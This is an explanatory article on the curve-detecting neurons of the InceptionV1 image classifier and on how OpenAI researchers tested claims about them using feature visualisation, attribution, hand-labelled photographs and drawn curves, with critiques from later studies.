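# Curve detectors and curve circuits in the InceptionV1 vision network

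## The network, its curve-detecting neurons and what was claimed about them

Curve detectors are artificial neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries in images. The best-studied examples are ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that a team at Google published in 2014. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation (such as an arch or a bowl) and more weakly as the curve turns away from it. The curve detectors formed without anyone designing them, during training that rewarded only correct names for the contents of photographs.

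Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI examined these ten neurons more closely than almost any other neurons in a trained network. They wanted to know whether a single neuron can have a function that a person can state in words and then check, and whether the weights connecting it to other neurons implement a procedure that a person can follow.

### How InceptionV1 is built

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, in *Going deeper with convolutions*. The network takes in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and gives a score to each of 1,000 categories. It was trained on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures labelled by category. Training starts from arbitrary values for the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. A computer runs a photograph through the network, compares the scores with the correct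 label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After very many repetitions the weights classify photographs well, but training produces no explanation of how they do it.

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products, together with a constant called the bias. The total is its pre-activation. A function called the ReLU (rectified linear unit) then sets negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones alone, which gives the neuron's activation:

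z = b + Σ wᵢaᵢ  and  a = max(0, z)

Here the aᵢ are activations in the previous layer, the wᵢ are the weights, b is the bias, z is the pre-activation and a is the activation. A neuron fires when a is above zero. Inputs with positive weights excite the neuron, and those with negative weights inhibit it.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which each neuron takes its inputs from a small window of the previous layer and applies the same weights wherever the window lies in the image. A single photograph therefore gives hundreds of activations per neuron, one for each overlapping patch (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*). Together these activations form a map of where in the picture the neuron fired, which engineers call a channel. The literature on curve detectors uses "neuron" for the whole channel. Counted this way, InceptionV1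 has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published the OpenAI work. The name 3b:379 means channel 379 of the layer mixed3b.

The receptive field of a neuron at one position is the patch of the original image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow with depth because each window covers several windows of the previous layer. The window sizes and step lengths in the design by Szegedy and colleagues give the following receptive field sizes for the relevant layers, in order from the pixels upward.

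| Layer | Largest receptive field, pixels on a side | Some of what its neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 | edges at one orientation, contrasts of colour |
| conv2d1 | 11 | edges, with less regard to exact position or to which side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 19 | lines, tiny curves, corners |
| mixed3a | 59 | early curves, small circles, triangles |
| mixed3b | 91 | curves (the ten curve detectors), spirals, boundaries of objects |
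| mixed4a | 171 | complex shapes, three-dimensional geometry |

The first five of these layers hold 1,056 neurons, about a tenth of the network.

From mixed3a onward, each layer has four parallel branches that take the same input. *Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes three of them as convolutions with 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 windows. The 3×3 and 5×5 branches each start with a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels to save computation. The fourth branch pools its input, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The layer then stacks all four outputs into one list of channels.

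The 480 channels of mixed3b come from four branches: 128 from the 1×1 branch, 192 from the 3×3, 96 from the 5×5 and 64 from pooling. Numbered from zero in that order, the 5×5 branch runs from channel 320 to channel 415, so it includes 3b:379. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) counted 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b, including neurons for circles, spirals and S-shapes as well as plain curves, and found all of them in the 5×5 branch. They put the probability of that happening by chance below one in 10²⁰. A wide window helps detect curves, but it can't be the whole reason they are grouped there, because the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, one layer earlier, specialises in colour and contains no curve-related neurons.

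### The OpenAI study

Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018. In the middle of that year he noticed that the curve neurons formed a family, and he made the first plots of how their activation changes with orientation. Nick Cammarata then carried out most of the detailed curve experiments, with Gabriel Goh and others. Olah presented the general ideas in a keynote talk in 2019. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) published them in *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020, as three claims that they called deliberately speculative. The first is that networks consist of understandable features, where a feature is a property of the input that a neuron or a combination of neurons tracks. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits arise in different networks. Curve detectors were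 the essay's first example.

A full article on the behaviour of the ten neurons followed later in 2020. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), published on 30 January 2021, covered the weights that produce this behaviour. The group had expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months on it. They also split the single paper they had planned into three, on behaviour, circuits and the comparison of different models. Distill's list of articles includes only the first two.

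Much of this work relied on feature visualisation, which *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) had described earlier. The procedure starts from an image of random noise. A computer calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the chosen neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats. Without constraints, this tends to produce high-frequency patterns that look like static, so researchers jitter, rotate or rescale the image between steps to favour patterns that still activate the neuron after such changes. The method helps separate what causes a neuron to fire from what merely correlates with its firing. Photographs that excite a neuron also contain many unrelated things, whereas a synthetic image contains only what the optimisation put there to make the neuron fire. However, each image shows only one extreme case, and a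 neuron may have others. Adding a "diversity term", which rewards the procedure for producing several images that differ from each other, partly addresses this.

With that term switched on, the neuron 4e:55, deeper in InceptionV1, yields images of cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic, and one with a single meaning pure. Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each has 25 possible interpretations.

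Their explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading features over neurons that also have other uses. As evidence, they gave a neuron in the layer mixed4c that detects cars. The next layer has no equally clean car detector, and the car signal goes to a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Later layers can still tell the two apart so long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. A network can pack in many features this way because a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, warns against treating the two terms as synonyms, because superposition is one hypothesis about why the polysemanticity researchers observe occurs. The post gives three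 ways polysemanticity can occur without superposition.

### The dispute over meaningful neurons

By 2020, much published work had cast doubt, for two different reasons, on standard accounts of deep learning, in which early layers detect edges, middle layers detect parts and late layers detect whole objects.

One reason to doubt the curve detectors was that image classifiers seemed to depend on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 31.2% for GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly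 well on ImageNet*, built a network that detects small local features and ignores how they are arranged. With patches of only 33 by 33 pixels, its top five guesses included the right label for 87.6% of images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that standard datasets contain patterns that predict the label very well but that people cannot make sense of. If networks rely on such features, an apparent curve detector might really be responding to a texture or faint pattern that tends to accompany curves.

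The other reason was that readable neurons might not matter much. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each neuron for how far it favours one category. With μ_max as its average activation on its best category and μ_rest as its average over all the others, the score is

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

which runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (active for one category only). They then switched neurons off and measured the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage had a correlation of just 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs the correlation was negative, at −0.428. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, concluded that the selectivity of single neurons may be a red herring. A language model supplied a further case. Its "sentiment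 neuron" had become well known for seeming to track whether a review was favourable, but Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), found that a classifier lost very little without it and did better with 100 neurons picked at random.

Other researchers had evidence that single neurons do carry meaning. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found that individual neurons matched labelled visual concepts more often than random mixtures of the same neurons did. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one neuron hardly changes a network's overall accuracy, but found that it severely damages accuracy on a handful of categories. Bau and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested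 a scene classifier with 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. When they removed the 20 neurons most important for a given category, accuracy on that category fell almost to chance. When they removed the other 492 instead, it stayed high.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Geirhos and colleagues measured the network's final classifications, and a network could compute shapes in its middle layers but still give texture more weight when it classifies the image. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective neurons are for categories and noted that they had not examined selectivity for features. Curves occur on clocks, wheels and bowls, so a good curve detector could well get a low selectivity score even if the network depended on it heavily.

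In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the texture finding, objecting that the mixed pictures carried fragments of shape inside their textures and spread the texture over the background. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the squares, but only 28% with a 6×6 grid, where people kept 76%. Squares in the finer grid are about 37 pixels wide, much smaller than the receptive field of a curve detector, so shuffling them breaks up the arcs that a curve detector responds to. The large drop in accuracy is what one would expect if the network relies heavily on curves and other local shapes. This is indirect evidence at best, because the comparison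 did not include InceptionV1 and the test did not examine the internal workings of any network.

### Why curves

In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah said that machine learning had no tradition of evaluating claims about what a neuron detects. He estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well. But to persuade a sceptic, they needed one case they could examine thoroughly.

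Hardly anyone disputes that the first layer of a vision network learns Gabor filters, small striped patterns of weights that respond to edges at a particular orientation. Curves suited the purpose because a curve detector is only a modest step beyond these filters, while a detector for ears or faces is a much larger one. Curves are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can vary radius, orientation or colour one at a time and record the response. And mixed3b is only a few convolutions away from the image, so a researcher can follow every chain of connections back to the pixels. The task is still not trivial, as reliable curve detection in natural photographs was a hard problem for conventional computer vision. But curve detectors are about the most favourable case available, so success with them leaves open how neurons in the later layers would fare.

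Olah and colleagues also defined curve detectors narrowly. The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. The definition excludes neurons that use curves to detect something else, such as a circle or a spiral, and neurons that detect straight lines or sharp corners.

### The four claims

It is fairly easy to show that when one of the ten neurons fires strongly, the image contains a curve. The 2020 article on their behaviour made four stronger claims, each of which could be disproved in a different way.

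- Causality: the curve itself makes the neuron fire, and not something that merely tends to occur with curves. Many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379 show clocks, for instance. The claim would fail if the neuron kept firing for clock faces without their curved rims, or if feature visualisation produced something other than curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to a wide variety of curves, over a large range of radii and with little regard to colour, brightness or texture. Clear curves at the preferred orientation that left the neuron silent, merely because of their colour or a moderate change of radius, would count against it.
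- Purity: the neuron is not polysemantic and has no meaningful secondary function. A second, unrelated type of image that regularly made it fire strongly would refute this. Weak responses to straight edges and angles would not, because the researchers regard them as a natural by-product of the way the network detects curves.
- Family: the curve detectors collectively cover every orientation. A range of orientations at which none of them responds would be enough to refute it.

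Purity is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires showing that no other kind of stimulus activates the neurons. No finite set of images can rule out a rare exception, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged. They offered seven lines of evidence for curve detectors and argued that any other stimulus must be rare or have a weaker effect.

All four claims concern what the neurons respond to. They would remain true even if the weights behind the neurons were impossible to interpret, or if the rest of the network did not use their output. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues make a claim about an algorithm. They say they recovered a non-trivial procedure from the weights and used its main ideas to build their own curve detectors. This claim could fail in a different way, because if they had misread the weights, a network they wrote by hand on the same principles should not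 behave like the original.

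## What makes the neurons fire in photographs

The OpenAI group first used feature visualisation on all ten curve detectors, then studied how the detectors respond to photographs from ImageNet. Some of this work required sorting hundreds of photographs by hand, so the group did that part for only one neuron, 3b:379, and expected the main findings to hold for the other nine.

### Images optimised to excite the neurons

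Feature visualisation produces a curve for each of the ten neurons, all at different orientations. The two sides of each curve have bright, contrasting colours, which suggests that the neurons fire more when the colour changes at the boundary. Small lines also stick out from the curve at right angles, an effect called combing.

The group then turned on the diversity term, which reveals the unrelated things that the polysemantic neuron 4e:55 responds to. For the curve detectors, it produced only more curves. If a curve detector responded about as strongly to something unrelated, that should have appeared here.

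These images are good evidence that curves are enough to make the neuron fire, but weaker evidence that nothing else is. Olah and colleagues regard them as causal evidence because the optimisation adds only what makes the neuron fire more. However, the jittering and rotating between steps also shape the images, and some of the patterns they suppress may excite the neuron just as much.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can learn from feature visualisations what causes a neuron to fire. They reasoned that someone who knows the cause should be able to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph with a square. Participants saw nine reference images for a neuron in InceptionV1, then two copies of a photograph that strongly excites it, each with a different part covered.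 They had to pick the copy that still excited the neuron more, so chance was 50%. People who saw feature visualisations were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for people who saw photographs or other kinds of reference image and 60% for those who saw no reference images. Scores varied a lot from neuron to neuron. The sample also left out the 5×5 branch, which contains the curve detectors, and an arc may well be easier to recognise than the average feature.

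*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that did include the 5×5 branch. Participants chose which of two whole photographs would excite a neuron more. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic feature visualisations and 92% after seeing photographs, so the visualisations helped a good deal, but less than photographs did.

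Later research gives stronger reasons not to rely on feature visualisation alone. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added units to InceptionV1 that barely changed its accuracy but made the visualisations of its output neurons show whatever the researchers chose. In the unmodified network, they compared the activations caused by a category's visualisation with those caused by photographs of the same category. Through the first two thirds of the layers, these resembled each other about as little as photographs of different categories do. They also proved that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum is not enough, in general, to predict its other values without already knowing a lot about the function. They recommend the method for exploring and not for confirming. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, report that repetitive patterns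 and artifacts make many visualisations hard to recognise, though this is hardly a problem for images of plain curves. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that maximising a neuron's activation can lead to images quite unlike natural ones. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that, in a model that predicts brain activity, an optimised image drove the predicted response of a face-selective region about four times as hard as a portrait photograph did. None of these studies tested the curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues made their comparison with visualisations of neurons in the last layer, whereas 3b:379 is only a few convolutions from the pixels, and their theorem concerns the worst case. Still, their results suggest that the first experiment, which shows that a curve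 can make the neuron fire very strongly, is poor evidence about what makes it fire in an ordinary photograph.

The OpenAI group had similarly worried in 2020 that a neuron might behave quite differently at moderate activations than at extreme ones, or that a second kind of stimulus might also weakly excite it. Its responses to real images would show whether either was true.

### How often the neuron fires, and how strongly

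The group first looked at the distribution of pre-activations for 3b:379 across the dataset. Unlike activations, pre-activations show whether a neuron that didn't fire was close to firing or was strongly inhibited by other neurons.

The neuron's mean pre-activation was about −200, well below its threshold of zero, and it fired on only 11% of the photograph patches. A patch therefore has to contain something fairly specific to make the neuron fire.

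Above zero, the probability of an activation falls off exponentially as the activation gets larger:

p(a) ∝ e^(−a/s), for a > 0

Here s is the neuron's average activation when it fires. The group recognised the pattern because it forms a straight line when probability is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Each equal increase in activation divides the probability by the same factor, so very strong firings are extremely rare. Many other neurons have the same kind of distribution, and the group credits Brice Menard with noticing this first.

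The neuron's rare firing is consistent with detecting curves, since clear curves of the right size and orientation are uncommon in photographs, but it is also consistent with detecting almost any other uncommon thing. To find out what the neuron responds to, the researchers randomly sampled images from each level of activation and arranged them in order.

| Pre-activation of 3b:379 | What the images tend to contain |
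|---|---|
| strongly positive | curves like the one in the feature visualisation |
| weakly positive | imperfect curves: too flat, at a slightly wrong orientation, or with some other defect |
| near zero | straight lines, or no arc at all; some curves about 45 degrees off |
| strongly negative | curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation |

The bottom row is probably the most informative, because it shows that clear curves at the wrong orientation inhibit the neuron more than images with no curve do. If the neuron merely responded to strong contrast or general "curviness", those curves should excite it somewhat. The gradual change from row to row is also evidence against a sudden switch to a different kind of stimulus at moderate activations, which feature visualisation could have missed.

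The group's sampling of every activation level matters because the photographs that excite a neuron most can share something that the rest do not. Borowski and colleagues give the example of a feature that produces only 70% of a neuron's maximum activation, which would never appear among the extreme images. Choosing all photographs above a cut-off does not fully solve the problem. According to Zhou and colleagues, when strong activations are rare, such a selection tends to consist of images that only just qualify, so a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied the same network and drew images at random from ten equal intervals of activation for the same reason.

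### Which part of the photograph is responsible

An activation is a single number for a whole patch, so it does not indicate which part of the patch produced it. The photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly include many clocks, and someone who looked only at those photographs could reasonably conclude that the neuron detects clocks.

To settle this, the group used attribution, which divides the pre-activation of 3b:379 among the neurons in the layer before it, mixed3a. The contribution of neuron i at a given position is simply its term in the weighted sum:

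attributionᵢ = wᵢaᵢ

If an early curve in mixed3a has an activation of 50 and connects to 3b:379 with a weight of 0.4, it contributes 20. A neuron with the same activation and a weight of −0.2 contributes −10. The contributions and the bias add up to the pre-activation of 3b:379. This method of attribution is widely accepted for a single linear step, but researchers disagree a great deal about how to do attribution across many layers.

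Researchers usually multiply the weights of the 1×1 and 5×5 convolutions in the curve detectors' branch to get a single set of weights from each mixed3a neuron to each curve detector. This is an approximation because it ignores a ReLU between the two convolutions, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge.

A list of thousands of contributions is hard to read, so the group turned it into a picture. They

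1. ran the photograph through the network and recorded the activations in mixed3a;
2. multiplied each activation by the weight that connects it to 3b:379, and took the absolute value of the result;
3. used feature visualisation to make a new image that excites the mixed3a neurons in those proportions, at those positions.

The result is an attribution image, rendered in grey on a transparent background, that shows which features of the photograph most influenced 3b:379. Because of the absolute value, these include features that inhibited the neuron, such as a curve facing the wrong way. The disadvantage is that the image alone does not show whether a line raised or lowered the activation.

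The attribution images highlighted the curves in the photographs. The group concluded that the neuron fires for clocks because they contain curves, and that the association with clocks had not misled them.

This is better evidence than a collection of photographs, because it uses the weights through which the signal reaches the neuron. But the pictures use feature visualisation to represent the mixed3a neurons, so any fault in that method would carry over. Attribution also divides up the response to a photograph without changing the photograph. A more direct test of the explanation would be to cover the rim of the clock and measure the activation again, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with their squares.

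### Sorting photographs by hand

The group had described the photographs informally, and people who expect to find curves may find them too easily. Chris Olah therefore proposed labelling images without knowing how strongly each one excited the neuron. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into four classes this way.

- Curve: a curve at an orientation similar to the one in the neuron's feature visualisation, extending across most of the width of the image.
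- Imperfect curve: a similar curve with at least one significant defect. It might be too flat or slightly off in orientation, or an angle might interrupt the arc.
- Unrelated: no curve.
- Opposing curve: a curve more than 45 degrees away from the orientation in the feature visualisation.

The group divided the range of activations into bins 100 units wide and drew the same number of image patches at random from each. If they had sampled from the whole dataset at random instead, only about 88 of 800 patches would have made the neuron fire at all, most of them weakly.

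When the group compared the labels with the activations, the classes separated well, and at high activations the neuron was highly selective for curves. The classes fell in the same order as when the group had arranged images by activation, but this time the person labeling each image did not know its activation.

However, the neuron also fired on many images that Cammarata had placed in neither of the two curve classes. Attribution images showed faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge, because after hundreds of images an afterimage effect left him unable to tell whether a faint curve was really there. The group interpreted the neuron in these cases as a "superhuman curve detector", which finds curves that a person misses.

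That may be correct, but the reasoning is close to circular, because the labels were supposed to be an independent check on the neuron and the group used the neuron's own inputs to overrule them. The group could have tested this more fairly by giving the disputed images to new labellers, mixed with images that did not excite the neuron, and seeing whether they found more faint curves in the disputed ones.

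The study also had only one labeller, who was one of its authors. He did not know the activations, which rules out the simplest kind of bias, but he knew the hypothesis, and the class definitions refer to the neuron's feature visualisation. Much of the result depends on the imperfect curve class, and a study with one labeller cannot measure how often two people would disagree about what belongs in it. The study also covers only one of the ten neurons.

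Later work suggests how large labelling errors can be. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had nine paid online raters judge each of 300 images for clear-cut concepts such as "lizard". Individual ratings were wrong about 13% of the time. A careful researcher should make fewer errors on such easy concepts, but a faint arc in a small patch of a photograph is harder to label.

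### Why there is no precision-recall curve

The usual way to evaluate a detector is with a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the activation threshold changes. Precision is the proportion of images activating the neuron above the threshold that contain a curve. Recall is the proportion of images containing a curve that activate the neuron above the threshold.

The group explained why they did not estimate recall. An estimate would have required them to undo the equal sampling from each bin and weight each activation level by its true share of the dataset. When they applied this weighting, strong firings were so rare that they were invisible on the plot. Most of the images labeled "curve" now came from levels at which the neuron fired weakly or not at all.

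The detector seems to miss most curves, which the group put down at least partly to labelling errors combined with the rarity of curves. Suppose that one patch in 1,000 contains a clear curve at the right orientation, and that a labeller recognises all of these but also mislabels 1% of the other patches as curves. In a million patches, there would be 1,000 correct "curve" labels and 9,990 mistaken ones. A perfect detector that fired for all 1,000 real curves and nothing else would then appear to have a recall of only 9%.

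Leaving out the curve was reasonable, since the number would mostly have measured Cammarata's mistakes. But the labelling study therefore does not establish how many curves the neuron misses in photographs. The group used drawn curves partly to avoid this problem, because the experimenter knows exactly what is in a drawing.

More recent methods could probably give an estimate from photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the concept across all images, which has the same problem with rare concepts. Labelling a whole dataset for one neuron, with three raters per image, would cost them about $600. They cut the cost roughly 150-fold. They first use an inexpensive image model to predict which images are likely to contain the concept, so that people can label the most informative ones, and they correct statistically for the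 uneven sampling. They then use Bayes' rule to combine several people's ratings while allowing for their error rate.

### How much the rare strong firings matter

Counting every patch equally also raises a question about what to count. In 89% of cases 3b:379 outputs zero, and in most of the others it outputs a small number. A later neuron multiplies this output by a weight, so a large activation affects it more than a small one does. The group therefore measured each level of activation by its contribution to the expected value of the neuron's output, which is the activation multiplied by its probability density:

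contribution(a) = a · p(a)

The sum of these contributions over all activations is the neuron's average output. The following table shows the effect of the measure for an idealized neuron that fires in 11% of cases and has exponentially distributed activations. It lists activations as multiples of s, the average activation when the neuron fires.

| Activation | Share of all patches | Average activation within the band | Share of the expected value |
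|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 89.00% | 0 | 0% |
| 0 to 1 | 6.95% | 0.42 | 26% |
| 1 to 2 | 2.56% | 1.42 | 33% |
| 2 to 4 | 1.29% | 2.69 | 31% |
| above 4 | 0.20% | 5.00 | 9% |

Activations more than twice the average occur in about 1.5% of patches but account for about 40% of the neuron's total output. Activations above four times the average occur in one patch in 500 and account for 9%.

To find out how much of the output is due to curves, the group combined this measure with the hand labels. If q(a) is the proportion of labelled images at activation a that belong to a class, the share of that class is

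share = Σ a·p(a)·q(a) / Σ a·p(a)

Curves and imperfect curves together came to 55%. The group called this a conservative measure because strong activations may matter more than in proportion to their size. In a pooling branch, for example, the smaller values in each neighbourhood have no effect.

The table also helps in judging whether 55% is high. Under the same assumptions, a neuron would get this score if the strongest 22% of its firings were all for curves and the other 78% were all for something else. In reality the change is more gradual, because the neuron sometimes fires weakly for curves and strongly for other images. But the score is compatible with a neuron that is very selective when it fires strongly and rather unselective when it fires weakly.

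The other 45% of the output comes from images that Cammarata did not label as curves or imperfect curves. The group attributed this remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The faint curves in the attribution images support the first explanation for some of the images, but the group did not report how many, or what share of the 45% they represent. The second explanation is harder to test, since "misfire" could describe any response that does not fit the hypothesis. If an unrelated function accounted for much of the remainder, the images labelled "unrelated" should share a recognisable theme, and the group reported none. A strong second function therefore looks unlikely, but the labels can't rule out one that contributes a modest part of the neuron's output.

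## How the neurons respond to drawn curves and angles

The OpenAI group drew curves with a computer so that it could change one property and keep the others fixed. Photographs can't show precisely how a curve detector's response depends on the shape of a curve. ImageNet doesn't label the orientation or radius of curves, and clear curves are rare. When one photograph excites the neuron more than another, the two usually differ in colour, lighting and background as well as in their curves.

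### Earlier experiments on monkeys

The group took the idea from research on biological neurons that respond to curves. Many such neurons are in V4, an area about midway along the pathway that primates use to recognise shapes. Pasupathy (2006), in *Neural basis of shape representation in the primate brain*, describes her experiments there with Charles Connor. In the first, published in 1999, they recorded from 152 V4 neurons in monkeys while flashing 156 simple drawings of angles, curves and straight edges inside each neuron's receptive field. The angles and curves pointed in eight directions, 45 degrees apart, and had three levels of sharpness. About a third of the neurons had a single clear peak in their responses, at angles or curves of a particular sharpness and direction.

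Pasupathy and Connor found evidence against two simpler explanations for the neurons' responses. Among the third of neurons with a clear peak, single edges nearly always excited a neuron less than its best curve or angle did, and drawings that combined the same edges differently often had little effect. These results count against the explanation that a neuron that fires for a curve prefers a straight edge within it. The order of preference also stayed similar when the experimenters moved the drawings around, which counts against the explanation that only some drawings touched a sensitive spot in the neuron's receptive field.

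One of the other neurons shows why these checks were necessary, because with fewer drawings it could have been mistaken for a curve detector. It responded strongly to many different angles and curves, but these all had an edge at about 75 degrees, and the neuron also preferred 75 degrees in a separate test with plain bars.

Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, tested 109 neurons with 366 closed shapes that combined convex and concave pieces. Most responded to the curvature of the boundary at a particular position relative to the shape's centre. Predictions based on curvature and position had a median correlation of 0.46 with the real responses, and 0.57 when they also included the curvature of the adjoining parts of the boundary. Predictions based on the orientation of edges or bars stayed below 0.3.

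A physiologist can study one cell for only an hour or two, but even a black-and-white patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns. Experimenters therefore choose drawings that test a particular hypothesis. A network gives the same response to the same image every time and can be tested for as long as needed, so the OpenAI group could use a much finer grid of drawings. The group still had to decide which properties to vary, and drawings can rule out only the alternatives that someone thought to draw.

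In AlexNet, an older image classifier, a neuron that responded to long edges at one orientation seemed to prefer sharp points facing the upper left when researchers tested it with the shapes from the 2001 experiment. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) describe this neuron, from the second convolutional layer, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network trained for image classification*. The curvature formula fitted its responses to the shapes about as well as it fitted those of the best V4 neurons. But the photographs that excited it most contained straight lines at one orientation, and the pointed shapes had excited it because they had long edges at that orientation. Experiments that rely on drawings therefore need to include straight lines and compare the results with photographs, as the OpenAI group's did.

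### Activation across orientation and curvature

The group's renderer drew curves with a chosen orientation and curvature, the two properties that seemed from the photographs to matter most. Curvature is how quickly a line's direction changes along its length. An arc of a circle with radius r has curvature 1/r, so a tight curve has high curvature and a straight line has none. The group measured the neuron's activation for every combination of orientation and curvature and displayed the results as a heatmap, with colour showing activation. Orientation varies from left to right, and the curves become straighter towards the top.

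The group expressed each activation in standard deviations from the neuron's average over the dataset. The strongest activations reached 24 standard deviations above that average, and came from drawings with an orientation and curvature similar to those in the neuron's feature visualisation.

The activations of 3b:379 follow an exponential distribution, which makes extreme values much more common than a bell curve would, under which a response of 24 standard deviations would practically never occur. For an idealised neuron with the same distribution and firing rate, one standard deviation is about 0.46 times its average activation when it fires, so 24 standard deviations above the mean is about 11 times that average. Roughly one patch in 570,000 would excite such a neuron this much. A bare arc can therefore match some of the strongest responses to photographs. This supports the claim of causality,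 because a clock's hands and numerals are evidently not needed.

Such strong responses to plain drawings would be less likely in later layers. Pospisil and colleagues studied the AlexNet neurons that most resembled V4 neurons, and compared the photograph that excited each neuron most with the drawn shape that did. The photograph excited the neuron about twice as much as the shape in the second to fourth convolutional layers, but more than eight times as much in the final layer. Neurons in the final layer presumably need texture, colour and other details that simple shapes lack.

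Researchers have since reused the method. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the Distill series, applied it to neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth areas on the other. *Curve Circuits* used drawn curves to compare the natural detectors with those in its hand-written network. Gorton made the same kind of plot for the original neurons and for features found in the same layer by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. She also discovered that the Lucent software library's version of InceptionV1 contained small errors in a normalisation layer that significantly changed the network's behaviour, so anyone who repeats the experiment should check that they have the original network.

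### Why the active region is triangular

The region of high activation in each heatmap is roughly a triangle with its point at the top. A nearly straight curve excites the neuron only over a narrow range of orientations, while a tight curve excites it over a wide range. This is because a tight curve contains more orientations, not because the neuron becomes less selective for orientation as curves tighten.

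The direction of a circular arc changes by 1/r radians for every pixel travelled along it. Over an arc of length L, the total turn Δ is therefore

Δ = L/r radians

An arc 60 pixels long is about two thirds of the width of the neuron's receptive field. It turns through 60/60 = 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, at a radius of 60 pixels, and through a quarter of a radian, or about 14 degrees, at a radius of 240 pixels. The table also gives the greatest distance between the arc and a straight line joining its ends.

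| Radius, pixels | Turn over 60 pixels of arc | Greatest distance from a straight line, pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 115° | 13.8 |
| 60 | 57° | 7.3 |
| 120 | 29° | 3.7 |
| 240 | 14° | 1.9 |
| infinite (a straight line) | 0° | 0 |

Suppose that the neuron fires whenever some part of the arc faces its preferred direction, φ₀. If the middle of the arc faces the direction φ, the rest of it faces every direction from φ − Δ/2 to φ + Δ/2. The arc then includes the preferred direction whenever

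|φ − φ₀| ≤ L/(2r)

The neuron therefore responds to a range of orientations L/r wide. This range grows in proportion to the curvature, 1/r, and falls to zero for a straight line, so the responses form a triangle on a plot of orientation against curvature. A complete circle includes every orientation, so it contains the preferred orientation of every curve detector.

This is a simplification, because the neuron also responds to parts of a curve that are slightly off its preferred direction. The tip of the real triangle therefore has some width, and the neuron responds partially to straight edges (curves with an infinite radius) within a narrow band of orientations.

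The table shows why this response would be hard to avoid. At a radius of 240 pixels, the arc is never more than two pixels away from a straight line, so a neuron that responds to such shallow curves can hardly ignore straight edges altogether. Responding to a wide range of radii therefore makes a neuron somewhat less selective for curves. Excluding straight edges completely would probably also exclude many real curves.

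### Colour, brightness and fill

The group also varied the colour and brightness of the curves and compared outlines with filled shapes. The detectors' responses stayed largely the same. Olah and colleagues report that the detectors also respond as expected to curves on various backgrounds.

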